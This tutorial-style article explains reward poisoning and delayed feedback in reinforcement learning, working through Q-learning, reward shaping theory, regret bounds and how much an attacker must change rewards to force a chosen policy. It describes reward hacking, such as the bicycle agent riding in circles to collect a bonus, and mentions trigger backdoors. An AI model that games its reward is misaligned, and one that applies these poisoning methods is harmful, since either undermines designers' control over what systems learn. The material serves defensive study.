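# Reward poisoning and delayed feedback in reinforcement learning

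## How a reward shapes a policy and where feedback can be falsified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a number, the reward, for what it did. The agent tries different actions and gradually favours those that have brought the highest rewards, without being shown the correct one. Researchers have used the method to play Go and video games, drive simulated cars, choose what a shop recommends and tune language models.

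Reward poisoning is the deliberate falsification of an agent's rewards while it is still learning. In the related problem of delayed feedback, the rewards are true but arrive late, so the agent may credit them to the wrong actions. Both problems harm learning because the reward is the agent's only information about its task, which leaves it no way to check a reward that looks wrong.

### A game with five cells

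Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, use a game small enough to work through by hand. It has five cells in a row, here called A, B, C, D and G. The agent moves left or right, but if it moves left from A, it hits a wall and stays in A. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, except the step into G, the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one play of the game).

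The cell the agent occupies is the *state*, and left and right are the *actions*. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, for instance "always go right". The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards marked down by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, walking straight from A to G returns −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.458. Bumping into the wall forever returns −1.

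The states, the actions, the reward rule and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so an agent in C faces the same prospects whether it came from B or from D.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total discounted reward expected from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. In A, going right has a Q-value of 0.458. Going left gives a reward of −0.1 and leaves the agent in A one step later, so its Q-value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.458, or about 0.312. The *action gap* is the difference between the Q-values of the best action and another action, here 0.146. In D the gap is 0.38 because the goal is one step away. An attacker therefore needs a smaller change in Q-values to alter the agent's choice in A than in D.

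### One false reward, followed through

The agent does not know these values at the start. In Q-learning, the algorithm that most of the theory of reward poisoning builds on, it keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and landing in state *s′*, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

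The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate the new experience replaces. The term in the large brackets is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the true Q-values with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The learning rates for each entry must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

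In this example, every entry starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent goes left from A and hits the wall. With the true reward of −0.1, the entry for left in A becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.1 + 0.9 × 0) = −0.05. The entry for right is still 0, so the agent now correctly prefers right.

If an attacker replaces the −0.1 reward with +1, the same update gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.5, and the agent prefers the wall.

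Suppose the episode stops there, and in the next one the agent starts in B and tries left. This time the attacker does nothing, so the agent lands in A and receives the true reward of −0.1. But the update also uses the highest entry for A, which is the corrupted 0.5. The entry for left in B becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.175. Without the earlier forgery it would have been −0.05. Left now looks better than right in B as well, although every reward the agent has received in B was true.

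The error also fades slowly. If the first episode had continued in A, an agent that always takes the action with the highest entry would have hit the wall eight more times, receiving the true reward of −0.1 each time, before the entry for left fell below 0 and the agent tried right. Each of those moves ends in A, so each update uses the inflated value of A to calculate the new entry for left.

False penalties spread less than false rewards. If the table is reset and the attacker changes the reward for reaching G from 1 to −1, the entry for right in D falls to −0.5 instead of rising to 0.5. When the agent next steps from C to D, the update uses the maximum over the entries for D, which is the 0 for left. The entry for right in C therefore becomes −0.05, where honest rewards would have made it 0.175. C misses out on a gain, but the −0.5 does not spread beyond D.

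### Larger learners

A table is fine for five cells. Backgammon has about 10^20 states, and no table will hold them. A *deep Q-network* replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and puts out an estimate for each action. The agent stores its experiences, each a state, an action, a reward and a next state, in a *replay buffer*, and training draws random samples from it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity that training minimises:

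$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\left(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, 𝒟 is the buffer, and the target *y* is the bracketed sum from Q-learning, the reward plus the discounted best next value. A forged reward becomes part of *y*. The buffer stores that reward, so training may use it many times. Since all states share the same weights, raising one estimate also changes the estimates for states that look similar. Watkins and Dayan prove convergence only for a table, so their proof does not apply here, and they warn that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations.

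*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The network puts out a probability for each action, and training changes the weights so as to raise the expected return,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where τ is an episode played with the current policy. In practice the agent plays a batch of episodes and then makes each action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used example. A forged reward at step 40 therefore changes the credit for the action at step 40 and, in most versions, for the 39 actions before it. PPO discards its episodes after a few updates, so the forgery does not linger in a buffer. It can linger in another way: a policy that has all but stopped taking some action also stops collecting the evidence that would restore it.

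Both kinds of learner can work *online*, acting and learning at once, or *offline*, from a dataset collected beforehand. An online agent that has learned something false will act on it, and unaltered rewards may then correct the error, as they slowly did at the wall. An offline agent cannot correct itself this way because it cannot try actions and see what reward follows. Zhang and colleagues also consider the offline attack easier, because the attacker has all the data at once, whereas someone attacking an online learner has to alter each reward as it passes, before knowing what the agent will do next.

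### The route from the world to the learner

A reward is based on an observed event, such as a click, a purchase or the time a visitor spends on a page in a recommender system, or the mood of the user's reply in a conversational program. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that compliments its user. A friendly user says thanks, and the system records a positive reward. A hostile user pretends to be angry, and the system records a negative one. The hostile user falsifies the reward without breaking into the system, because the reply itself is false and every later stage handles it correctly.

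In a robot or a car, the reward comes from a sensor. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, treat the reward as something the agent perceives through its sensors, as it does the state. On that view, someone who tampers with a sensor may falsify the reward and the state at once.

Next, a program turns the raw signal into a number. The program may be one line of code that reads a game score, a classifier that labels sentiment, or a verifier that checks a language model's answers. Anyone who can edit this program, or the data it learned from, controls the rewards it issues. Demontis and colleagues say an attacker could also tamper with the learner's training code, though they think this is less likely.

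The reward then travels over a channel to the learner. Zhang and colleagues place their attacker on this channel, where it reads the true reward $r_t$ and passes on $r_t + \delta_t$. The timing of rewards is also vulnerable here, since messages can be delayed, lost or delivered out of order even without an attacker. Finally, the reward may be stored in a log or a replay buffer, where an attacker can change it after seeing how the whole episode turned out.

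Changing *when* a reward arrives can do the same harm as changing its value. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act*, in *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, presents an agent's history as the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, reward. In such a record, only a reward's position links it to an action. If the reward of 1 for reaching G in the five-cell example is delayed by one step, it arrives after the first move of the next episode. If that move is the agent's first try at going left from A, the learner records a reward of 1 for hitting the wall and the entry becomes 0.5, the same value the forgery produced. This is a *misplaced reward*, a true reward credited to the wrong state and action. With a *matched delay*, the reward comes just as late but carries a record of the move that earned it, so the learner still credits the step from D to G, only later.

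### Attackers and their limits

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) sorts earlier attacks by what they corrupt, including rewards, the agent's actions (changed before they take effect) and the environment's transition rules. Attackers who poison rewards differ in what they want, what they know, how they respond and how much they are allowed to change.

An *untargeted* attack aims only to make the agent perform badly. A *targeted* attack aims to make it learn a particular policy, the *target policy*. In the five cells, Zhang and colleagues' attacker wants the agent to keep hitting the wall whenever it is in A. Under their definition, a target policy can specify acceptable actions for only a few states, and the attack is successful for as long as an acceptable action has the highest entry in each of those states. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a computer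 opponent that learns to help the player it should be trying to beat.

A *white-box* attacker knows the environment and the learner. Zhang and colleagues' attacker sees the agent's whole table at every step and knows everything except future chance events. Demontis and colleagues say this assumption is often unrealistic, but it suits a worst-case test. A *black-box* attacker sees only the interaction between agent and environment, and may have to learn how to attack along the way. Demontis and colleagues instead use "black-box" only for an attacker with no knowledge, and call partial knowledge "gray-box".

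A *non-adaptive* attacker decides in advance how much to change the reward for each action in each state. An *adaptive* attacker adjusts its changes according to what the agent has learned so far. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling a wireless network, gives a simple example of an adaptive attack. The attacker leaves the rewards alone while the agent's estimated Q-value is low. Once the estimate passes a threshold, a sign that the agent has found something that works, the attacker either flips the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1.

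The *attack budget* limits how much an attacker can change the rewards, and papers define it in different ways. A per-step budget caps each change, $|\delta_t| \le \Delta$. A total budget caps their sum over training, $\sum_t |\delta_t| \le B$. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also assumes that only a fraction ε of the agent's steps have corrupted rewards. Turning a reward of −0.1 into +1 takes a change of 1.1. A per-step cap of 0.5 never allows that change, but it allows a change of 0.5 at every step. A total budget of 2 allows the change of 1.1 once and leaves 0.9 for other changes. Whether an attack counts as small therefore depends on which limit a paper uses.

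### Noise, reward hacking and attacks on a finished policy

Many rewards are inaccurate even though no one has poisoned them. Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows random rewards if their mean depends only on the state and the action. If the step into G gave a reward of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the table would still converge to the right values, but more slowly.

The errors in forged rewards need not average out. A non-adaptive forgery can even satisfy the theorem's conditions, in which case Q-learning converges to the Q-values for the forged rewards. Some changes do no harm, such as doubling every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. An adaptive forgery breaks the conditions because the average reward now depends on the agent's own Q-table. A miscalibrated sensor that always reads too high in one cell misleads the agent in the same way as a non-adaptive attacker, but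 it is an error rather than poisoning, and its behaviour will not change when someone installs a defence.

In *reward hacking*, the agent earns reward in a way the designers did not intend, without any outsider tampering with it. Suppose a designer adds a reward of 0.5 for every step into C, to mark progress. For an agent in D, walking into G is worth 1, but stepping back and forth between D and C forever is worth about 2.16, so a competent learner will do that instead. Securing the reward channel would not prevent this, because the learner already receives the reward exactly as the designer wrote it.

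Another group of attacks changes the inputs to a policy that has already been trained, for example by altering a few pixels in a video-game frame so that the agent picks a bad move. Zhang and colleagues point out that such attacks do not modify the policy, so the agent plays as before once the altered pixels are removed. Two cases share features of both these attacks and poisoning. Some attackers poison the training so that the policy misbehaves only when they later insert a trigger pattern into its input. And the learners in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* pick up a new task after ordinary training has ended, using the record of recent steps in their input, so a false reward at that stage still changes what they learn.

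## Theory: how false and late rewards change the best policy

Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so do many other changes, some of which would look alarming in a log of the agent's rewards.

### Changes that do no harm

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, and added an extra reward to each move from *s* to *s′*:

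$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that the optimal policies stay the same for any choice of Φ. They were studying *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent through a task whose real reward comes rarely. But the theorem holds no matter who adds the rewards or why, so it also applies to forged rewards.

The proof is short. Add up the extra rewards over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, discounting as usual:

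$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes and only the two ends remain. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term with $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ($s_0$). The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same constant. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy a journey takes depends only on its start and end.

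Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, goes through the version for Q-values. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides of the equation that defines the true Q-values gives the equation for the shaped task, so

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The same number is subtracted from the value of every action in a state, so the action gap does not change. The identity also holds for the value of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

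A forgery that would be enormous under any of the usual attack budgets can still leave the best policy unchanged, as an extreme case in the five-cell game shows. The numbers are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published source. Keep γ at 0.9, set Φ(A) to 100 and every other potential to 0. Stepping from B into A now adds 90 to the reward, far more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. But stepping out of A subtracts 100, and hitting the wall there subtracts 10. An agent that enters A for the 90 therefore loses either 100 on its next move or 10 on every later move forever, and with discounting each of these losses comes to 90. In A itself, the Q-values for left and right become −99.688 and −99.542, and the gap between them is still 0.146.

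When an episode ends, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ no longer vanishes. The usual remedy, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to set the potential of every terminal state to 0. Suppose Φ(G) is −3 instead, and every other potential is 0. The step into G then gives a reward of 1 − 2.7 = −1.7. Wandering among the other cells forever gives a total of −1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal. The 2.7 penalty for entering G would be cancelled if the agent could stay there, because it would receive 0.3 per step from then on, worth 2.7 in total, but the episode ends before it can receive those rewards.

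The theorem also covers only the policy an agent should end up with, and the agent can perform badly while learning it. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping with Φ is equivalent to starting the learner's value estimates at Φ, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) recount in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. If Φ(A) is 100, the agent learns as if it had started with the estimate that A is worth 100, and it has to lower that estimate through experience.

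Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this kind of effect with a PPO agent on a 9 × 9 grid, where the agent sees only a small patch of its surroundings. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap separates the start from the goal, and touching the lava ends the episode with no reward. Their potentials are negative everywhere except at terminal states, where they are 0, so a step into lava earns a positive shaping reward. With a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into lava halfway along the route earns a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Dying is still never optimal, because the shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total either way. Yet this potential more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training, and it did not detectably speed up learning compared with no shaping. A potential based on the shortest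 walkable path did speed up learning in the lava task. On a second map, some runs with that potential got stuck in loops and never learned, which Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not fully explain.

### What the converse covers

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reproduces in full. If no potential can produce a given extra reward *F*, then there exist a transition rule and a true reward function for which no policy that is optimal with *F* is optimal without it. Each such *F* therefore does harm in at least one task, but not necessarily in the one at hand. For example, adding 0.01 to the reward for the step from D to G in the five cells does not fit the potential form, but it only makes the right policy slightly more attractive. Ng and colleagues claim only that changes outside the potential form *may* lead to suboptimal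 policies unless one assumes more about the task.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) characterises every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of a known task, a larger set than the potential-based changes. Jenner and colleagues show that for someone who knows only that certain moves are impossible, potential shaping is still the only addition guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, provided that different actions can lead to different next states wherever more than one next state is possible.

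Even specialists have misjudged which reward changes preserve the optimal policy. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one, and Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the optimal policy.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

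The best-known example of a harmful bonus predates the theorem. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. They report, in a passage Klassen quotes, that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap, it collected the bonus while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away. This was reward hacking, but an outsider who added the same bonus to the reward channel would have caused the same behaviour.

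Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states in which every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100 and there is no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do that forever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that takes the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a step back loses 4. Going forward and back then loses 2, as it did with no bonus.

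Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate the value of such a bonus in their grid. They reward the agent for any increase in potential and don't penalize decreases. Around any closed loop where the potential varies, the bonus therefore equals half the sum of the absolute changes in potential, so the agent gains reward on every lap. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns. Repeating this forever yields a discounted total of about 2.0 at γ = 0.99, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. In 20 training runs with this bonus, no agent learned the task.

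*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that, contrary to a common simplification, a safe bonus can give positive rewards on single steps around a loop. Only its discounted total has to be the same for every policy. Someone who inspected the rewards one at a time could therefore mistake a harmless change for one that causes the bicycle's problem, or the reverse.

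### How a small bias grows with the horizon

The grid bonus was small on any one step and large over a lifetime of steps. In general, a false reward *b* on every step adds up to

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, called its *horizon*. It multiplies the bias by ten at γ = 0.9 and by a hundred at γ = 0.99.

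An agent can walk to a goal that gives a reward of 10 on the 21st step and nothing before then. It can also stay in a loop where an attacker has forged a reward of 0.1 per step and the true reward is 0. This example is derived from the definition of the return, not taken from a published source. With discount factor γ, walking to the goal is worth 10γ²⁰ and staying in the loop forever is worth 0.1/(1 − γ). Looping for a while before leaving gives a weighted average of these two values, so the agent does best either to leave at once or never to leave. The last column gives the smallest forged reward per step that would keep the agent in the loop.

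| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of the goal | Best policy | Forgery needed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 | loop | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | goal | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 3.6 | goal | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 8.2 | loop | 0.082 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 9.8 | loop | 0.0098 |

With the same false reward, the agent loops when the discount factor is 0.99 but goes to the goal when it is 0.9. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the false reward needed to make the agent loop by a factor of eight, because the agent receives the goal reward once but the false reward on every step.

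Making an agent more short-sighted can fail to protect it, as the first row shows. At a discount factor of 0.8, the goal is discounted so heavily that the agent prefers a false reward of 0.1 per step. The false reward needed to mislead the agent is largest at a discount factor of 20/21, or about 0.95, where the horizon is about 21 steps, just long enough to include the goal. With a false reward of 0.1 per step, the agent chooses correctly only for discount factors between about 0.89 and 0.987.

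A bias can change the best policy even when it is the same everywhere. If a miscalibrated sensor reads *b* too high on every step of a task that never ends, every policy's value rises by the same b/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, it also stops the extra reward. In the five-cell example, if the sensor adds 0.3 to every reward, an ordinary move earns 0.2. Wandering forever is then worth 2, while the step into G gives only 1.3, so the best policy is never to enter G.

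Small reward errors can also have only a limited effect. If no reward is off by more than Δ, no policy's return is off by more than Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A worse policy can therefore appear better than another only if their true returns differ by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). With errors of up to 0.1, this margin is 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99. An attacker who wants the agent to learn a particular policy has to overcome such differences in return in each state the policy covers, so how much the attacker must change the rewards depends on the task as well as the discount factor.

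### True rewards on the wrong actions

The derivations under this heading, which work out what misplaced rewards do to a learner, come from no published source.

Suppose every reward arrives exactly *k* steps late and carries no record of the move that earned it. At step *t* the learner files the reward that arrives under its present state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, although the agent earned it *k* steps earlier. Over many steps, the average reward on file for action *a* in state *s* is

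$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t-k} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right].$$

Now suppose the policy has no memory, so that it picks $a_t$ from the present state alone, perhaps with some randomness. Once the state is known, the action then carries no further information about what happened *k* steps ago. It drops out of the average:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t-k} \mid s_t = s\right] = \tilde r(s)$$

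Every action in a state appears to give the same immediate reward, so Q-learning can distinguish between actions only by the discounted value of the next state. The agent learns something useful only if the action affects the states that follow and the late reward arrives in those states.

A two-step task shows both outcomes. The agent starts in a hall and picks the left or the right door. The left door earns 1 and the right door earns 0, but the reward arrives one step late, when the agent is already in the room beyond. Leaving the room earns no reward of its own and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9.

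If each door leads to its own room, the agent learns that the left room gives a reward of 1 and the right room gives 0. In the hall, it values going left at 0.9 and going right at 0. The true values are 1 and 0, so the delay shrinks the gap slightly, but the agent still learns to go left.

If both doors open onto the same room, the reward in that room appears to equal the agent's average reward. An agent that goes left 30% of the time estimates the room's reward at 0.3 and values both doors at 0.27. No amount of data will separate the two values, so chance decides which door the agent ends up preferring.

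The average rewards that the agent records also change when its policy changes. In the five-cell game, suppose that rewards arrive one step late and every episode starts in A. An agent that walks straight to the goal receives about 1 in A, which is the late reward from the previous episode, and −0.1 on the last step. Based on these rewards, staying in A looks best, because a reward of 1 on every step would be worth 10. The agent therefore starts bumping into the wall to stay in A, but it receives −0.1 on every further bump, and its estimate for A falls again. As with an adaptive forgery, the average reward depends on what the agent has learned so far, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem does not apply.

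There are several remedies for a fixed delay. A learner that knows *k* can shift its log of rewards back by *k* places, so that each reward lines up with the action that earned it. A learner that does not know *k* can use a policy with memory. If it takes the same door for a hundred episodes in a row, nearly all the rewards it receives in that time belong to that door. Or the designer can add the last *k* actions to the state, so that the state always records the action that earned the current reward. With two actions and a delay of ten steps, this multiplies the number of states by 1,024.

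The effect of a delay also depends on the algorithm. Some methods add up the rewards that arrive after an action, without substituting an estimate for the next state. In the shared room, the 1 for going left still arrives later in the same episode, so the total is 0.9 after going left and 0 after going right. More generally, the total is the true return multiplied by $\gamma^k$, plus some rewards from before the action. Those earlier rewards add noise, but under a fixed delay they do not depend on the action. This does not hold for rewards that are still on their way when the episode ends, which the learner either loses or counts in the next episode.

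Variable delays are more dangerous because an attacker who controls the timing can make the agent learn the wrong policy using only true rewards. Suppose a single state has two buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 1, the right button always gives 0, and the agent records a reward of 0 for any step on which nothing arrives. The attacker holds back each 1 until the agent next presses the right button. The agent then records an average reward of 0 for left and a positive average for right, so it comes to prefer right.

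The attack keeps working after the agent has switched. If the agent explores at random on a tenth of its moves, it still presses the left button on about one move in twenty. In 1,000 moves it earns about 50 true rewards, which the attacker delivers across 950 presses of the right button, so the average reward is about 0.05 for right and 0 for left. The agent now earns 0.05 per move instead of the 0.95 it could have earned. An auditor who compared the rewards sent with the rewards received would find the correct values and the correct total.

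One kind of learner is immune to this. The simplest policy-gradient method, without a discount, adjusts the probability of every action in an episode in proportion to the sum of all the episode's rewards:

$$\hat g = \left(\sum_t r_t\right)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Reordering the rewards within an episode does not change their sum, so every term of the update stays the same. This holds only if every reward arrives before the update, no reward crosses into another episode, and the policy does not take rewards as input, since their order would then affect its actions. The signal is very noisy because each action is also credited for everything else that happened in the episode. The usual ways to reduce the noise are discounting, counting only the rewards that follow an action, and subtracting a learned estimate for each state, but all of these make the timing of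 rewards matter again.

### Late rewards that keep their record

With a matched delay, the learner knows which move earned each reward, but it has to choose more moves before that reward arrives. Theorists measure the resulting loss as *regret*.

*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) studies delayed feedback in the simplest setting, the multi-armed bandit, which has no states. In each of *T* rounds, the learner picks one of *A* arms (options) and incurs a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The loss from round *t* arrives $d_t$ rounds later, labeled with *t*. The regret is the learner's expected total loss over the *T* rounds minus the expected total loss of the single arm that would have done best if played in every round. A *no-regret learner* has regret that grows more slowly than *T*, so its average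 regret per round goes to zero.

Suppose an adversary fixes all the losses and all the delays in advance, in whatever way is worst for the learner. The best achievable regret, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is then

$$\sqrt{AT} + \sqrt{D},$$

where *D* is the sum of all the delays. The first term is the price of learning with no delay at all. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 100 rounds each time, *D* is about a million. Ignoring constants, the two terms are about 141 and 1,000, or 0.11 per round. Over a million rounds with the same delay, the figure falls to about 0.011. The delay makes learning much slower here, but the learner still gets there. Only when the total delay grows as fast as *T*², which means that a typical loss is outstanding for a fixed share of the whole run, does the guarantee become empty.

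If each arm's losses instead come from a fixed probability distribution, delay costs far less. The extra regret depends on the largest number of losses outstanding at any one time, $\sigma_{\max}$, and on how much worse each arm is than the best one, $\Delta_i$. Up to logarithmic factors it is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{A}\sum_i \Delta_i.$$

With two arms 0.2 apart and a delay of 100 rounds, that comes to about 10 in total, however long the learner runs. Schlisselberg and colleagues give a single algorithm that achieves both bounds, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't need the type of losses to be specified in advance.

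Under a matched delay, an arm's average contains only losses from that arm, although some are missing at any moment. Q-learning can likewise wait for a move's reward to arrive and then update that move's entry as usual, so the learning target stays the same. When rewards are misplaced, as with the shared room behind two doors, the two doors' averages are equal in the limit, and an agent that prefers the wrong door has regret that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

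A matched delay can still bias the learner's estimate for a time if its length depends on the reward. Suppose an option pays 1 half the time, at once, and 0 the other half, with each 0 arriving 100 rounds later. After 50 plays, every reward received is a 1. After 10,000 plays, about 50 zeros are still missing, and the average is 0.5025 instead of 0.5. Schlisselberg and colleagues cite Lancewicki and colleagues (2021) on delays of this kind. They also mention a model by Pike-Burke and colleagues (2018) in which the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in a round. That model lies between matched and misplaced rewards, because the values are correct but the learner can't see which play earned which reward.

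Similar bounds hold when there are states and the agent's actions affect where it goes next. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, consider *K* episodes of *H* steps each, with *S* states and *A* actions. An adversary fixes the losses of every episode in advance, and the agent does not know the transition probabilities. The losses from an episode arrive some number of episodes later, and *D* is now the sum of those delays. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of

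$$H\sqrt{SAK} + H\sqrt{D}.$$

Kulkarni and colleagues prove an upper bound of

$$H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK} + H^3\sqrt{D},$$

again up to logarithmic factors. This is the first to match the lower bound in the number of states, actions and episodes and in the total delay all at once. A gap remains in the length of an episode: for episodes of ten steps, the delay term in the guarantee is 100 times the one in the lower bound. For tasks with infinitely many states that a linear model with *d* features can describe, they obtain $d^3H^4\sqrt{K} + d^{3/2}H^3\sqrt{D}$.

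Delay can do more harm when an algorithm depends on fresh feedback. In *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*, Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) study two players with opposed interests who both learn as they play. Without delay, some algorithms predict the next feedback from the last, which keeps the players' combined regret below a constant however long the game lasts. Esposito and colleagues cite a finding that a one-round delay can break this guarantee for a standard algorithm of this type. Their own algorithm ties each update to several past actions, including those whose feedback has just arrived. When both players use it, their regret stays in proportion to $\sigma_{\max} + 1$. Against an arbitrary opponent, regret is of order $\sqrt{T + D}$, much as in the bandit problem.

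Kulkarni and colleagues even add delay on purpose. Their algorithm evaluates the policy used in one episode with data from later episodes, keeping only the runs that could equally well have come from that policy. Data from earlier episodes would be less suitable because the learner used it to compute the policy. The agent keeps updating its policy while it waits for the later data, as it would if the feedback were simply late. The delay adds regret of the same order as the error the algorithm would have anyway from estimating values with limited data.

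## Theory: when an attacker can force a chosen policy, and at what cost

To force a chosen policy, an attacker has to change the rewards enough to make that policy look best. The necessary change is easiest to calculate for a stored dataset, where the attacker edits the recorded rewards and the agent then computes the best policy for the edited data. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, showed that finding the smallest edit that works is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can solve it without getting stuck on a solution that is only locally best. In their experiments, the attacker forced the target policy on the learner with small changes to the rewards.

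### The smallest change that works

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, treat an attacker who can alter the rewards, the transition rules or both. If the attacker alters only the rewards, the problem is to find the forged reward function *R′* closest to the true one *R* for which the target policy π† wins by a margin ε:

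$$\min_{R'} \lVert R' - R \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi^\dagger) \ge \rho(\pi) + \epsilon \ \text{ for every other policy } \pi$$

Here ρ(π) is policy π's average reward per step, with later steps counting for less if there is a discount. When the transition rules stay the same, ρ is a weighted sum of rewards, so each constraint is a linear inequality, which makes the problem convex.

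Comparing the target policy with every alternative would take far too many constraints to write down. With two actions and 100 states, there are about 10^30 alternatives. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only needs to compare the target policy with its *neighbours*, the policies that differ from it in a single state, and in this example there are 100 of them. The proof assumes that every policy visits every state.

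The solution is a simple formula if the attacker leaves the rewards for the target policy's own actions alone. For any other action *a* in state *s*, the attacker subtracts

$$\Delta^*(s,a) = \left[\,Q^\dagger(s,a) - V^\dagger(s) + \frac{\epsilon}{\mu(s)}\,\right]^+$$

from the reward, where the plus sign means that negative values count as 0. $V^\dagger(s)$ is the return from following the target policy from *s* onwards. $Q^\dagger(s,a)$ is the return from taking *a* once and following the target policy after that. The difference is what the agent would gain by deviating once. The last term pays for the margin, and μ(*s*) is the share of time that the neighbour policy spends in *s*. If that share is 1%, a margin of 0.01 adds 1 to the required change, because a penalty in a state the agent rarely visits hardly affects its average reward.

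In the five-cell game, Zhang and colleagues' target policy is to hit the wall in A and go right everywhere else. Starting from A, this policy returns −1, while walking to the goal returns 0.458. If the target policy doesn't have to win by a set margin, the attacker must subtract 1.458 from the reward for going right in A. The two actions then tie, and any further reduction makes hitting the wall the better action.

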